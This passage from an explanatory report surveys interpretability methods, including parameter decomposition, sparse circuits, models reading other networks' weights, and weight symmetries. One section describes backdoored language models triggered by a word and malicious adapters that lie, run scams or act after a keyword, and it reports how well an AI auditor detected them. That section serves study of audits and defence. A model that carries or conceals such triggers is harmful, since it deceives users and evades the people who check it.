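The four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that keeps this prediction, again adversarially removing everything else. They then estimated how strongly each remaining part influences the others on this sentence.

Two pathways stand out. One begins at "princess", where parts in the first layer's MLP respond to words about women. In the last layer, attention carries this information to "lost", where another part raises the score of "her". Removing that part from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The attention follows a general pattern of looking at the previous token and has nothing to do with gender. The other pathway begins at "lost". It detects a verb and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow one.

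Even these parts don't fit their labels perfectly. One in the first layer responds to female names, but also to other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

The pathways contain only six parts. With everything else removed, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, and they also work for "The lady lost". But when an adversary chooses which of the other parts to leave in, the probability falls below 0.0005. The set that survived adversarial pruning has 150 parts. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, many of the remaining parts are needed to suppress other pathways that would predict different words, which the six fail to do. Even the larger set is incomplete, because its probability for "her" drops to 0.443 under adversarial removal.

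The sentence "The prince lost his crown" gave a similar result, with 160 parts, 95 of which had also appeared at the same positions for the princess sentence. This set also has a six-part version. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only those six parts, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts the male pronoun by default.

The removal test therefore determines how complicated the explanation looks. Many methods for finding circuits, the small subnetworks behind particular behaviours, delete everything outside the circuit at once and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect these methods to make explanations look simpler than they are, as happened with the six parts.

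### Editing the weights by hand

If a part's label is accurate, a person should be able to predict what changing the part will do. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and has little or no activity on other colons. They left its reading pattern alone and replaced its writing pattern with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

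The edit did what they had predicted, but a small add-on to the same matrix, conventionally trained on 947 examples, did it with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the add-on still had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text, but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. Most behaviours are unlikely to be handled by so few dedicated parts.

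### Decomposing only part of the behaviour

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) say in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing the largest language models would require several orders of magnitude more scale. They save computation by decomposing only what a model does on chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large catch-all part per matrix. The catch-all stays in full on other text, but an adversary may remove any amount of it on the chosen inputs, so the small parts must account for the model's behavior there.

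Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the same four-layer model and chose CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried.

They also tested a 12-layer model on two habits of Python programmers, who import the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". They swapped the writing patterns within each of two pairs of parts. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence for the parts, because they had not been trained for such a swap. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left the other text out of the training, the resulting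 parts explained the two phrases equally well, but removing them caused heavy side effects.

They acknowledge that short, memorised phrases are an easy case. Auditors face a different difficulty because they have to choose the inputs in advance. If none of those inputs triggers a hidden behaviour, the behaviour stays in the catch-all and is not taken apart.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) take apart weight matrices in Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model with about eight billion weights. They tie each rank-one part of a matrix to one feature of the activations, so that the part acts only when the feature is present. They train the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, which is easier than preserving the output of the whole model many layers later.

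Cao and colleagues worked with larger models, but they decomposed only one matrix in each of three models. In Qwen-3-8B, it was an attention matrix in layer 17. They also dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. In a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, a language model picked the odd text out 62% of the time for their parts and 20% of the time for parts from adversarial decomposition, which is no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and the developers of adversarial decomposition might have tuned it differently, but the result suggests that success on a four-layer model won't automatically carry over to larger ones. The higher score shows that the new parts are easier to label, but the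 test didn't measure whether they would survive adversarial removal.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues built the sparse OpenAI models described in the first section. They avoid decomposition by training a less tangled network from the start. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep a smaller share as training proceeds, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

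They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well after they replaced every other unit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

For the task of closing a string with the matching quotation mark, the circuit works in two steps:

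1. In the first MLP, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value to the end of the string, where its sign decides between the two marks.

Nine of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the network are enough for this, so the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Some but not all of the components kept the same meaning throughout the training data.

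In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, which implies that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes in both the circuit and the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how the full model handles new inputs is stronger evidence than a good score on the task used to find the circuit.

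Gao and colleagues also ran the removal test in both directions. A circuit performs its task when they replace everything else with averages, and the full model does badly when they delete only the circuit. They concede that replacing parts with averages is an imperfect test. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. The princess sentence shows how a circuit can give the right answers without matching the model's computation.

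A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models as translations of existing ordinary ones. In early experiments, changing the quotation-mark signal in such a translation also changed which mark the ordinary model chose.

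### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds across all the data a model was built for.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of these places, each as a short Python function. One weight, for example, matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

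To score a description, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the description applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and that restoring it only where the description applies leaves the loss 0.0001 too high. This recovers 90% of the increase. A second test restored the weight only where the description did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the increase, the second recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of all tokens.

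A weight passed only if its result held up on ten fresh samples of text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. With a single fresh sample, the rates were 35% and 17% in the sparse models and 9% and 5% in the ordinary ones, which means that much of the apparent success in the ordinary models was luck. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

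These rates may be too low, because the Python functions examine only nearby tokens and can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". But even in the sparsest model, most non-zero weights lack a description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### Labelled parts are not a rule set

A rule set, as defined in the previous section, can replace the network because a person can apply it to a new input and get the answer. The circuit for quotation marks comes close to being such a rule set for one narrow choice. None of these methods has produced a complete rule set for a language model.

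| Work | What it covers | What it delivers | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | nearly all matrices of a four-layer model | labelled parts, partial circuits for a few sentences | how the parts combine in general |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | chosen inputs in models of four and 12 layers | labelled parts, successful edits | everything in the catch-all |
| Cao and colleagues | one matrix in each of three models | labelled parts | the other matrices |
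| Gao and colleagues | simple tasks in sparse models | small circuits, some of them fully traced | most of the models' behaviour |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | a sample of single weights | descriptions of when a weight matters | what the weight computes |

Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams of the princess sentence use a single number to show how strongly one part influences another in that sentence. The diagrams omit the formula that connects the parts, so nobody could compute the model's output from them alone. Non-linear steps, such as the units of an MLP, make this formula difficult to give, because the effect of one part depends on what the others contribute.

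Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build a full account of the model by combining explanations of single inputs, so they require that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination. If one set of parts explains the princess sentence and another explains a closing bracket, a model with both sets should still get both right. If a decomposition passes only the weaker test, the parts for the bracket might make the model get the pronoun wrong. It is still unclear how much adversarial robustness is enough for explanations to combine in this way, and they are unsure whether their decomposition has it.

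## Auditing a network from its weights alone

Parameter decomposition still depends on running a model on text, so it can miss rare behaviour. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a commercial language model could identify what some networks do by reading their weights, without running them.

Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November. They claimed that a general-purpose language model can read or write another network's weights directly, without training it, and called this weight-space programming. They used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Astra named the game a small network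 had learned to play, the shape an image generator drew and the language a tiny transformer had learned. Astra also wrote game-playing networks from scratch and repaired faulty networks by changing a small share of their weights.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, began testing these claims the next day and reproduced the main results in three days. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that both reading and writing are narrower abilities than the post suggested.

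### Networks written by a language model

In the game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The MIT group used a miniature version on a 10-by-10 grid. Six inputs per cell record which kinds of object the cell contains. The network passes these 600 inputs through two layers of 32 units each to choose among six actions. Astra received the game's source code and had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code.

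The MIT group's network scored 517, and the three that Goworek and colleagues obtained scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra might have memorised such a network, so Goworek's group invented two variants of the game, a mirror image and an upside-down board, and asked Astra for networks to play them. These networks averaged 515 on both variants, while a network written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0 on the variants. This is good evidence that Astra works from the rules it receives.

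The MIT post also compared Astra's network with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The trained network scored only 25 after 500 million steps. It was probably a weak baseline, because Goworek and colleagues cite other researchers who reached about 679 on the same game with better-tuned training, although those researchers may have computed the score differently.

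Goworek and colleagues asked several models to write the same strategy as a Python program, to separate the ability to play from the ability to write weights. The Claude models in the table come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI.

| Model | Released | Breakout score of its program | Breakout score of its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
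| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Opus 5.5's score of 112 is the average of three runs. One produced a network that scored 336, and the other two reached the output limit before producing any weights, so they counted as zero. In July, Opus 5 could already write a strong program, but its network was poor. Astra improved mainly at translating a strategy into weights.

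Writing should then work badly when no short program solves the task, and Goworek and colleagues found this with handwritten digits. Astra's networks recognised 50% of test images on average. Simply comparing each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82%, and a trained network of the same architecture reached 97%. Unlike the other two methods, Astra had no access to the images, so the comparison shows how much the data add to a verbal idea of a "7".

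### Why written networks can be read back

Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and, separately, Astra itself to translate Astra's Breakout network into Python. The models knew the rules of the game and could use Python to analyse the weights, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Each averaged a score of 502.9 over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

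The two translations also agree on how the network plays. Two units in the first layer track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. No connection responds to the bricks, so they don't affect how the network plays. This matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the weights.

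The two models had similar success with weaker networks by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, which had scored 336, 14 and 1. In every state tested, the translated programs matched these networks, including their mistakes.

Astra's network is easy to read partly because only 815 of its weights, or 4%, are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in the first layer. Opus 5.5 set 6% of the weights in its network.

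The size of the remaining weights helps too. Those leading into the second layer of Astra's network are in the hundreds. Suppose a unit multiplies the distance between the paddle and the landing column by 500. The result is 0 if the paddle is in place and 500 or −500 if it is one column off, large enough to outweigh every other influence on the action. Because the distance is a whole number of columns, the unit never produces a small, ambiguous value, and a reader can replace it with an if-then statement.

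Nothing in training favors such switches. A network trained by reinforcement learning for the same task used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08, so its choice of action can depend on many small contributions. However, Goworek and colleagues report decompiling only written networks, so their experiments do not measure how much harder a trained one would be to decompile.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found the same pattern in networks that language models wrote for 20 unpublished games. When the models could design the networks' architecture themselves, 93% of the weights they wrote were exactly zero, and 90% of the others were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the results programs in network form. Ordinary Python programs under similar limits solved 91% of the test episodes, compared with 79% for the networks.

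Written networks are also brittle. Lehmann tested other written networks with a fixed architecture. He found that the first update of standard reinforcement learning removed most of their success, and so did random noise of the same size. In 11 of 60 networks, less precise arithmetic alone changed some decisions. This brittleness makes it difficult to write a readable network first and then improve it by training.

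### What the first layer gives away

An auditor will usually face a trained network. The MIT group trained four such networks on the games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The answers therefore came from the weights, mostly those in the first layer.

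The prompt told the models what each input meant, such as "obstacle in this cell". During training, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. If no obstacle ever appears in a cell, that input is always zero and its weights keep their small starting values, whereas training can change the weights for cells where obstacles often appear. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared during training.

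A person can read this map too. In a blog post that Goworek and colleagues cite, Sean Goedecke used a few lines of code to turn the weights into a heatmap. The player's piece appears as a row in Breakout, a column in Pong and the corridors of a maze in Pac-Man.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than the layout. They trained networks on three games that the MIT group had not used, and asked Astra about each network three times.

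- **Whac-A-Mole.** The player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but its answers described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six.
- **Falling asteroid.** The player is an asteroid that must dodge bullets and hit the spaceship firing them. Astra correctly described a descent through moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It did not notice that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.
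- **Two-way shooter.** The player stays on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that these actions must shoot, because the player never leaves the row and yet both actions have strong weights. The other two runs described the targets as things to catch.

The third game shows that Astra can sometimes infer a mechanism from weights. More often, it recovered where things were and guessed the rest. A safety audit has to identify the mechanics Astra missed, such as what an action does.

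Ahmed tested Opus 5.5 on several image classifiers, which have no input labels as helpful as "obstacle". Each had about 125,000 weights, which Opus received as text, without tools. Opus recognised that two of the networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Part of its evidence was valid, because the last layer's weights do separate vehicles from animals.

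Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which leaves the network's computation intact. Opus still found the four outputs that belonged together but named them by CIFAR-10's usual class order. All nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. A reader who had traced the computation from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed the usual order.

Opus made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but it labelled that output "frog" when the output stood for trees. Opus reported 70% confidence that the network classified animal photographs.

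Local arithmetic worked better. Ahmed had stopped some networks after three training steps, and Opus estimated from their stored averages that they had trained for about three. An inspector could use such clues to check a claim about training, even if they do not explain the finished model. Most of these tests were run only once, and Ahmed concedes that it may be impossible for any reader to follow so many weights without a calculator.

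### Searching language models for hidden faults

The MIT post suggested that language models might find hidden problems in other models without running them, but it did not test the idea. One of its experiments gave reason for caution. According to Ahmed, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to please its users). It could tell after it was allowed to inspect the models' attention patterns.

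In a more direct test, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models as plain text, each with 190 million weights, and told it that one had a hidden fault. Astra could read and write files but could not run code. The faulty model produced gibberish whenever a certain trigger word appeared. In one version the fault was introduced throughout training, and in the other through extra training afterwards.

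Other tests used adapters, small sets of added weights that change how an existing model behaves. Two harmless adapters changed the model's tone, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Astra received one of each and had to pick out the malicious one. In a further test, the malicious adapter took effect only after a keyword. The table also gives results for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with public weights, excluding runs that reached its working limit.

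| What the model had to pick out | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model altered throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Language model altered after training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter that misbehaves after a keyword | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings | no better than chance |

Guessing would be right about half the time. It would get all ten answers right about 0.1% of the time, but seven or more right about 17% of the time, so Goworek and colleagues do not count the seven correct answers as good evidence. Guessing would get 23 or more of the 32 cases right about 1% of the time. But the ten runs all examined the same pair of models, and the 32 cases reused the same four adapters, so neither result shows how often Astra would recognise a new fault.

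Astra never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the model altered throughout training, it found that training had changed the weights for some very rare tokens, which looked untouched in the clean model. It took these tokens for the trigger, but the changes probably came from the gibberish. It was also wrong about the model altered after training, mostly concluding that somebody had trained that model to stop writing early.

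Goworek and colleagues think the first fault was easier to find because the two models came from separate training runs and differed widely. The model altered afterwards was the clean model with small changes spread over all its weights. This is a problem for audits, because the size of a difference between two models is not a reliable sign of whether it is harmful.

### How much of this was reading

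Several critics objected to the MIT group's claim that language models "natively" read weights. As Goworek and colleagues recount, Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model also used Python.

Honnibal's objection applies to the most publicised result, in which Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, and the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Astra examined the model's answers to practice problems as well as its weights. It traced the model's tendency to repeat itself to two layers. After the edit, the share of test answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

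The critic Curtis Pyke argued that the edit stopped this looping but did not make the model better at mathematics, and that the gain shrank sharply under other text-generation settings. The MIT group's own results partly support this. The edited model also became better at following instructions, as we would expect if it finished more of its answers. The group found no significant gain in mathematics when they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely looped. The edit was still a successful repair, but it doesn't show that Astra can add new abilities to a model.

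*Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that critics also questioned how much reading the raw weights helps to predict an edit's effects. In *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of work, language models could write small control networks from scratch, but they lacked the precision to repair or compress large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about where the ability comes from. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that it probably emerged only because Astra had learned from people's earlier experiments. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the results surprisingly capable research of a familiar kind and nothing "spooky". Goworek and colleagues suspect that training on coding tasks also contributed, but they cannot check because the companies do not disclose how they trained the models.

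It matters little to an auditor whether a model can read weights unaided. Goworek and colleagues reply to critics that a model can be useful without outperforming a person, because interpretability methods already produce more material than people can inspect. Auditors can also use tools. Weight Oracles, for example, trains a language model specifically to read the weights of small transformers and leaves part of the calculation to ordinary code. Its developers report up to 99% accuracy at simulating such transformers, according to Ahmed, who notes that this is little evidence of what a general model can do without that training.

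The replication also has limits. Most results come from one to five runs per model and task, all the networks were small, and only the digit task lacked an obvious program. Opus 5.5 and Astra, two of the models under study, wrote most of the code, and nobody has independently reviewed it. The ban on running the network during decompilation was only an instruction, although another AI agent later checked that the models had obeyed it. Goworek and colleagues present their findings as preliminary.

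### What a weights-only audit can certify

The strongest certificate available today is for a small, sparse network that a language model has written. An auditor can ask for a translation into code, read it, and run the code and the network on the same inputs to check that they agree. Because the certificate rests on this comparison, the auditor does not have to trust the language model that made the translation. If there are few enough possible inputs, the auditor can test them all.

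For a trained language model, reading the weights alone can at most give a reason to investigate further. In these tests, Astra could compare two candidates and knew that one was bad and the other harmless. An auditor normally has a single model and does not know whether anything is wrong with it. The experiments do not show how often Astra would raise a false alarm in that situation. Its approval would not mean much either, because it did no better than guessing on the adapters that misbehaved only after a keyword.

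## Why different weights can compute the same function

The size of a difference between weights is a poor guide to its effect, as Goworek and colleagues' sabotaged language models illustrate. One reason is that many changes to a network's weights don't affect its function. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry.

### Reordering and rescaling

Any network with one input, two ReLU units and no biases has the form

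f(x) = v₁·relu(w₁x) + v₂·relu(w₂x)

In the absolute-value network, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, and v₁ and v₂ are both 1. If we swap the units, w₁ becomes −1 and w₂ becomes 1. The network now computes relu(−x) + relu(x) instead of relu(x) + relu(−x), so its output is the same for every x.

We can also double a unit's input weight and halve its output weight. A ReLU multiplies its output by c whenever we multiply its sum by a positive number c, so

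(v/c)·relu(cwx) = v·relu(wx), for every c > 0

With c = 2, the positive unit becomes 0.5·relu(2x), which still returns 3 for x = 3. If the unit has a bias, we multiply that by c as well. A negative c would not work, because the unit would then respond to inputs of the opposite sign. Because c can be any positive number, training could give the positive unit different weights in the first section's example.

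Reordering works for layers of any width. Let W₁ be the table of weights into a layer, W₂ the table of weights out of it, and P a matrix that rearranges the units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give a one-line proof:

W₂Pᵀ·relu(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP·relu(W₁x) = W₂·relu(W₁x)

The first step holds because the ReLU acts on each number separately, so rearranging the numbers before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ puts the numbers back in their original order.

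A layer of d units has d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. We can choose the order of each hidden layer separately, so the total for an ordinary feedforward network is

d₁! × d₂! × d₃! × …

The 32 units in a single layer can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. The Breakout network that Astra wrote has two such layers, so there are about 6.9 × 10⁷⁰ ways to order the units within them.

Transformers are more restricted, because all their components add to the same residual stream and must use the same order for its numbers. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) work out the permitted reorderings from a network's code. In GPT-2 Small, they find 301 lists of numbers that can each be reordered independently: one for the residual stream, one for each of the 12 MLPs and two for each of the 144 attention heads. With the widths they report, the number of equivalent weight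 files has about 140,000 digits.

### Sign flips and changes of basis

Some networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, in place of the ReLU. It is a smooth S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the signs of a unit's input and output weights together:

(−v)·tanh(−wx) = v·tanh(wx)

Each unit's sign can be flipped or left alone, so 32 units have about 4.3 billion sign patterns for each ordering of the units. Tanh units can't be rescaled, however, because tanh(2z) is not twice tanh(z).

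Attention allows many more ways to change the weights without changing the function. A head computes a short list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds the products to get a score for how much attention to pay to that key's position. If the query is (2, 3) and the key is (1, 4), the score is 2 + 12 = 14. If the weights are changed so that the second query entry is also added to the first, and the first key entry is subtracted from the second, the query becomes (5, 3), the key becomes (1, 3), and the score is still 5 + 9 = 14.

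This is a change of basis. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, state the general rule. If W_Q and W_K are the tables that produce queries and keys, and G is any matrix whose effect can be undone, then

(W_Q G⁻¹)(W_K Gᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q G⁻¹ G W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The scores depend only on this product. The same applies to the two tables that determine what a head copies and how it writes the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, each G has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and two such matrices can be chosen freely for each head.

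A single entry of W_Q therefore has no meaning of its own, and anyone reading or comparing attention heads should use the products. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) do so in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, which also describes a symmetry of the residual stream. Many transformers normalise the stream by dividing it by its overall size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so we can rotate the whole stream if we adjust every table that reads from it or writes to it. GPT-2's layer normalisation also allows this once we move some of its operations into neighbouring tables.

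### When the function fixes the weights

Weights are identifiable if the function determines them up to the standard symmetries, which for ReLU networks are reordering and rescaling.

We can check by hand that the absolute-value network has this property. It outputs x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, and a ReLU unit without a bias outputs zero for one of those signs. One unit must therefore have a positive input weight, and its input and output weights must multiply to 1. The other must have a negative input weight, and its weights must multiply to −1. We can choose which unit is which and how to split each product between the two weights, but these choices only reorder and rescale the units.

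Researchers proved the first general results for tanh networks. As Grillo and Montúfar (2026) recount in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which a network with no superfluous units is the only one of its size that computes its function, apart from networks related to it by the standard symmetries. In 1994, Fefferman gave conditions under which the function of a tanh network determines even its architecture.

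A ReLU network's weights can be inferred from the bends in its output, where the slope changes. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off at a straight line, and the output usually bends there. The direction of the line gives the ratio between the unit's two input weights, and the size of the change in slope helps determine its output weight. A second-layer unit switches at a line that can change direction where it crosses a first-layer unit's line, and this change shows how the two units are connected. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), researchers have used these bends to reconstruct unknown networks by querying them.

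Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has some identifiable weight settings. Their theorem guarantees a whole region of these settings, so small changes to the weights preserve identifiability. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which knowing the function on part of the input space is enough to determine the weights. They note that identifiability can help attackers and expose training data, but that it also supports interpretation. If the function determines the weights, a feature found inside the network reflects the function rather than an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights.

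Such results limit how much the symmetries can explain. Grillo and Montúfar show that the number of independent ways in which a network's function can change is

number of weights − number of hidden units

The subtraction accounts for one rescaling per unit, which gives 20,486 − 64 = 20,422 for the Breakout network. A small random change to identifiable weights will therefore almost certainly change the function, even though an enormous number of weight settings elsewhere compute exactly the same function.

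### When further freedom remains

The region in the theorem may be small, and outside it many more changes can leave the function alone. The simplest cases involve units that the network doesn't need:

- A unit that computes relu(0·x − 1) is always zero, so its output weight can be anything.
- Two units can share one job. For example, 0.3·relu(x) + 0.7·relu(x) equals relu(x), and any other split that adds up to 1 would do as well.

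Removing the superfluous units would end this freedom, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that some networks with no superfluous units also have extra freedom.

Different weights can compute the same function when a unit never switches off. Suppose the first layer produces two numbers, a and b, and the second layer has to pass both on as separate outputs. Since a and b come from ReLUs, they are never negative, so applying ReLU again leaves a, b and a + b unchanged. The second layer can therefore use the units relu(a) and relu(b), or it can use relu(a + b) and relu(b) and recover a as relu(a + b) − relu(b). Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't turn one solution into the other, and both use the fewest units possible, which is two.

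Always-on units also make it possible to flip the sign of another unit's input weights and bias without changing the network's function, because relu(z) = z + relu(−z). The flipped unit computes relu(−z), and the always-on units supply the missing z.

In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) find another way that different weights can compute the same function in networks with two hidden layers. If a first-layer unit switches on or off only at inputs where every second-layer unit is off, the output doesn't show where the switch happens, so it may be possible to change the unit's weights without changing the function. They also construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers has only the standard symmetries, but the complete network has more. Checking a network layer by layer can therefore miss some of the weight changes that preserve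 its function.

For typical weights in one class of neural networks, all the equivalent settings have been described, and an algorithm can quickly decide whether two settings compute the same function. So although this problem is NP-hard in general, an inspector may face an easier case.

It is less clear how common hidden symmetries are in practice. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggests that a network is more likely to have them the deeper it is, and less likely as its input and layers grow larger together. Modern networks are both deep and wide, so we can't tell from this how likely they are to have hidden symmetries.

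### Matching the units of two networks

Before comparing the weights of two networks, we should undo the differences that don't matter. Alignment reorders the units of one network so that they match the units of the other. It has three steps:

1. Score every pair of units, one from each network. Weight matching gives a high score to units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Activation matching instead runs both networks on the same data and looks for units that respond alike.
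2. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which is known as the assignment problem.
3. Reorder the second network's units accordingly, along with the weights into and out of them.

Matching the highest-scoring pair first can lower the total score. Suppose unit A1 of the first network scores 0.9 with unit B1 of the second and 0.8 with B2, while A2 scores 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the pairing with the highest total for one layer.

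A layer's scores depend on the order of the units in the layers before and after it. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so practical methods improve one layer at a time and may end with a poor solution.

To test an alignment, researchers mix the two sets of weights and measure the loss along the straight line between them. If L is the loss, A and B are the two sets of weights, and λ runs from 0 to 1, then

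barrier = the largest value of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)]

The part in square brackets is the loss we would expect if the loss changed evenly from one network to the other. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero and their losses are similar.

The order of the units matters when we average two networks' weights. The absolute-value network and its swapped copy both compute |x| exactly, but averaging 1 and −1 makes both input weights 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. If we swap the copy's units back before averaging, the result computes |x| exactly. Reordering doesn't correct differences in scale, though. The units relu(x) and 0.5·relu(2x) compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives 0.75·relu(1.5x), which is 12.5% too large.

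### How far alignment goes with retrained networks

In a paper published in 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that standard training leads retrained networks to the same low-loss region, with no barrier of higher loss between them, once their units are put in matching order. Git Re-Basin, from the same year, supported this conjecture with algorithms that removed the barrier between separately trained ResNets, although the ResNets had to be modified first.

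The conjecture remains unproven. Theus and colleagues report that formal proofs have been hard to find and that the support is mostly experimental, although Han and colleagues write that Entezari and colleagues demonstrated the conjecture.

Theus and colleagues tested it on transformers. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from four seeds, and two GPT-2-style language models on text from books. All the models had six layers. The table gives the barrier for each kind of alignment.

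| Alignment | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
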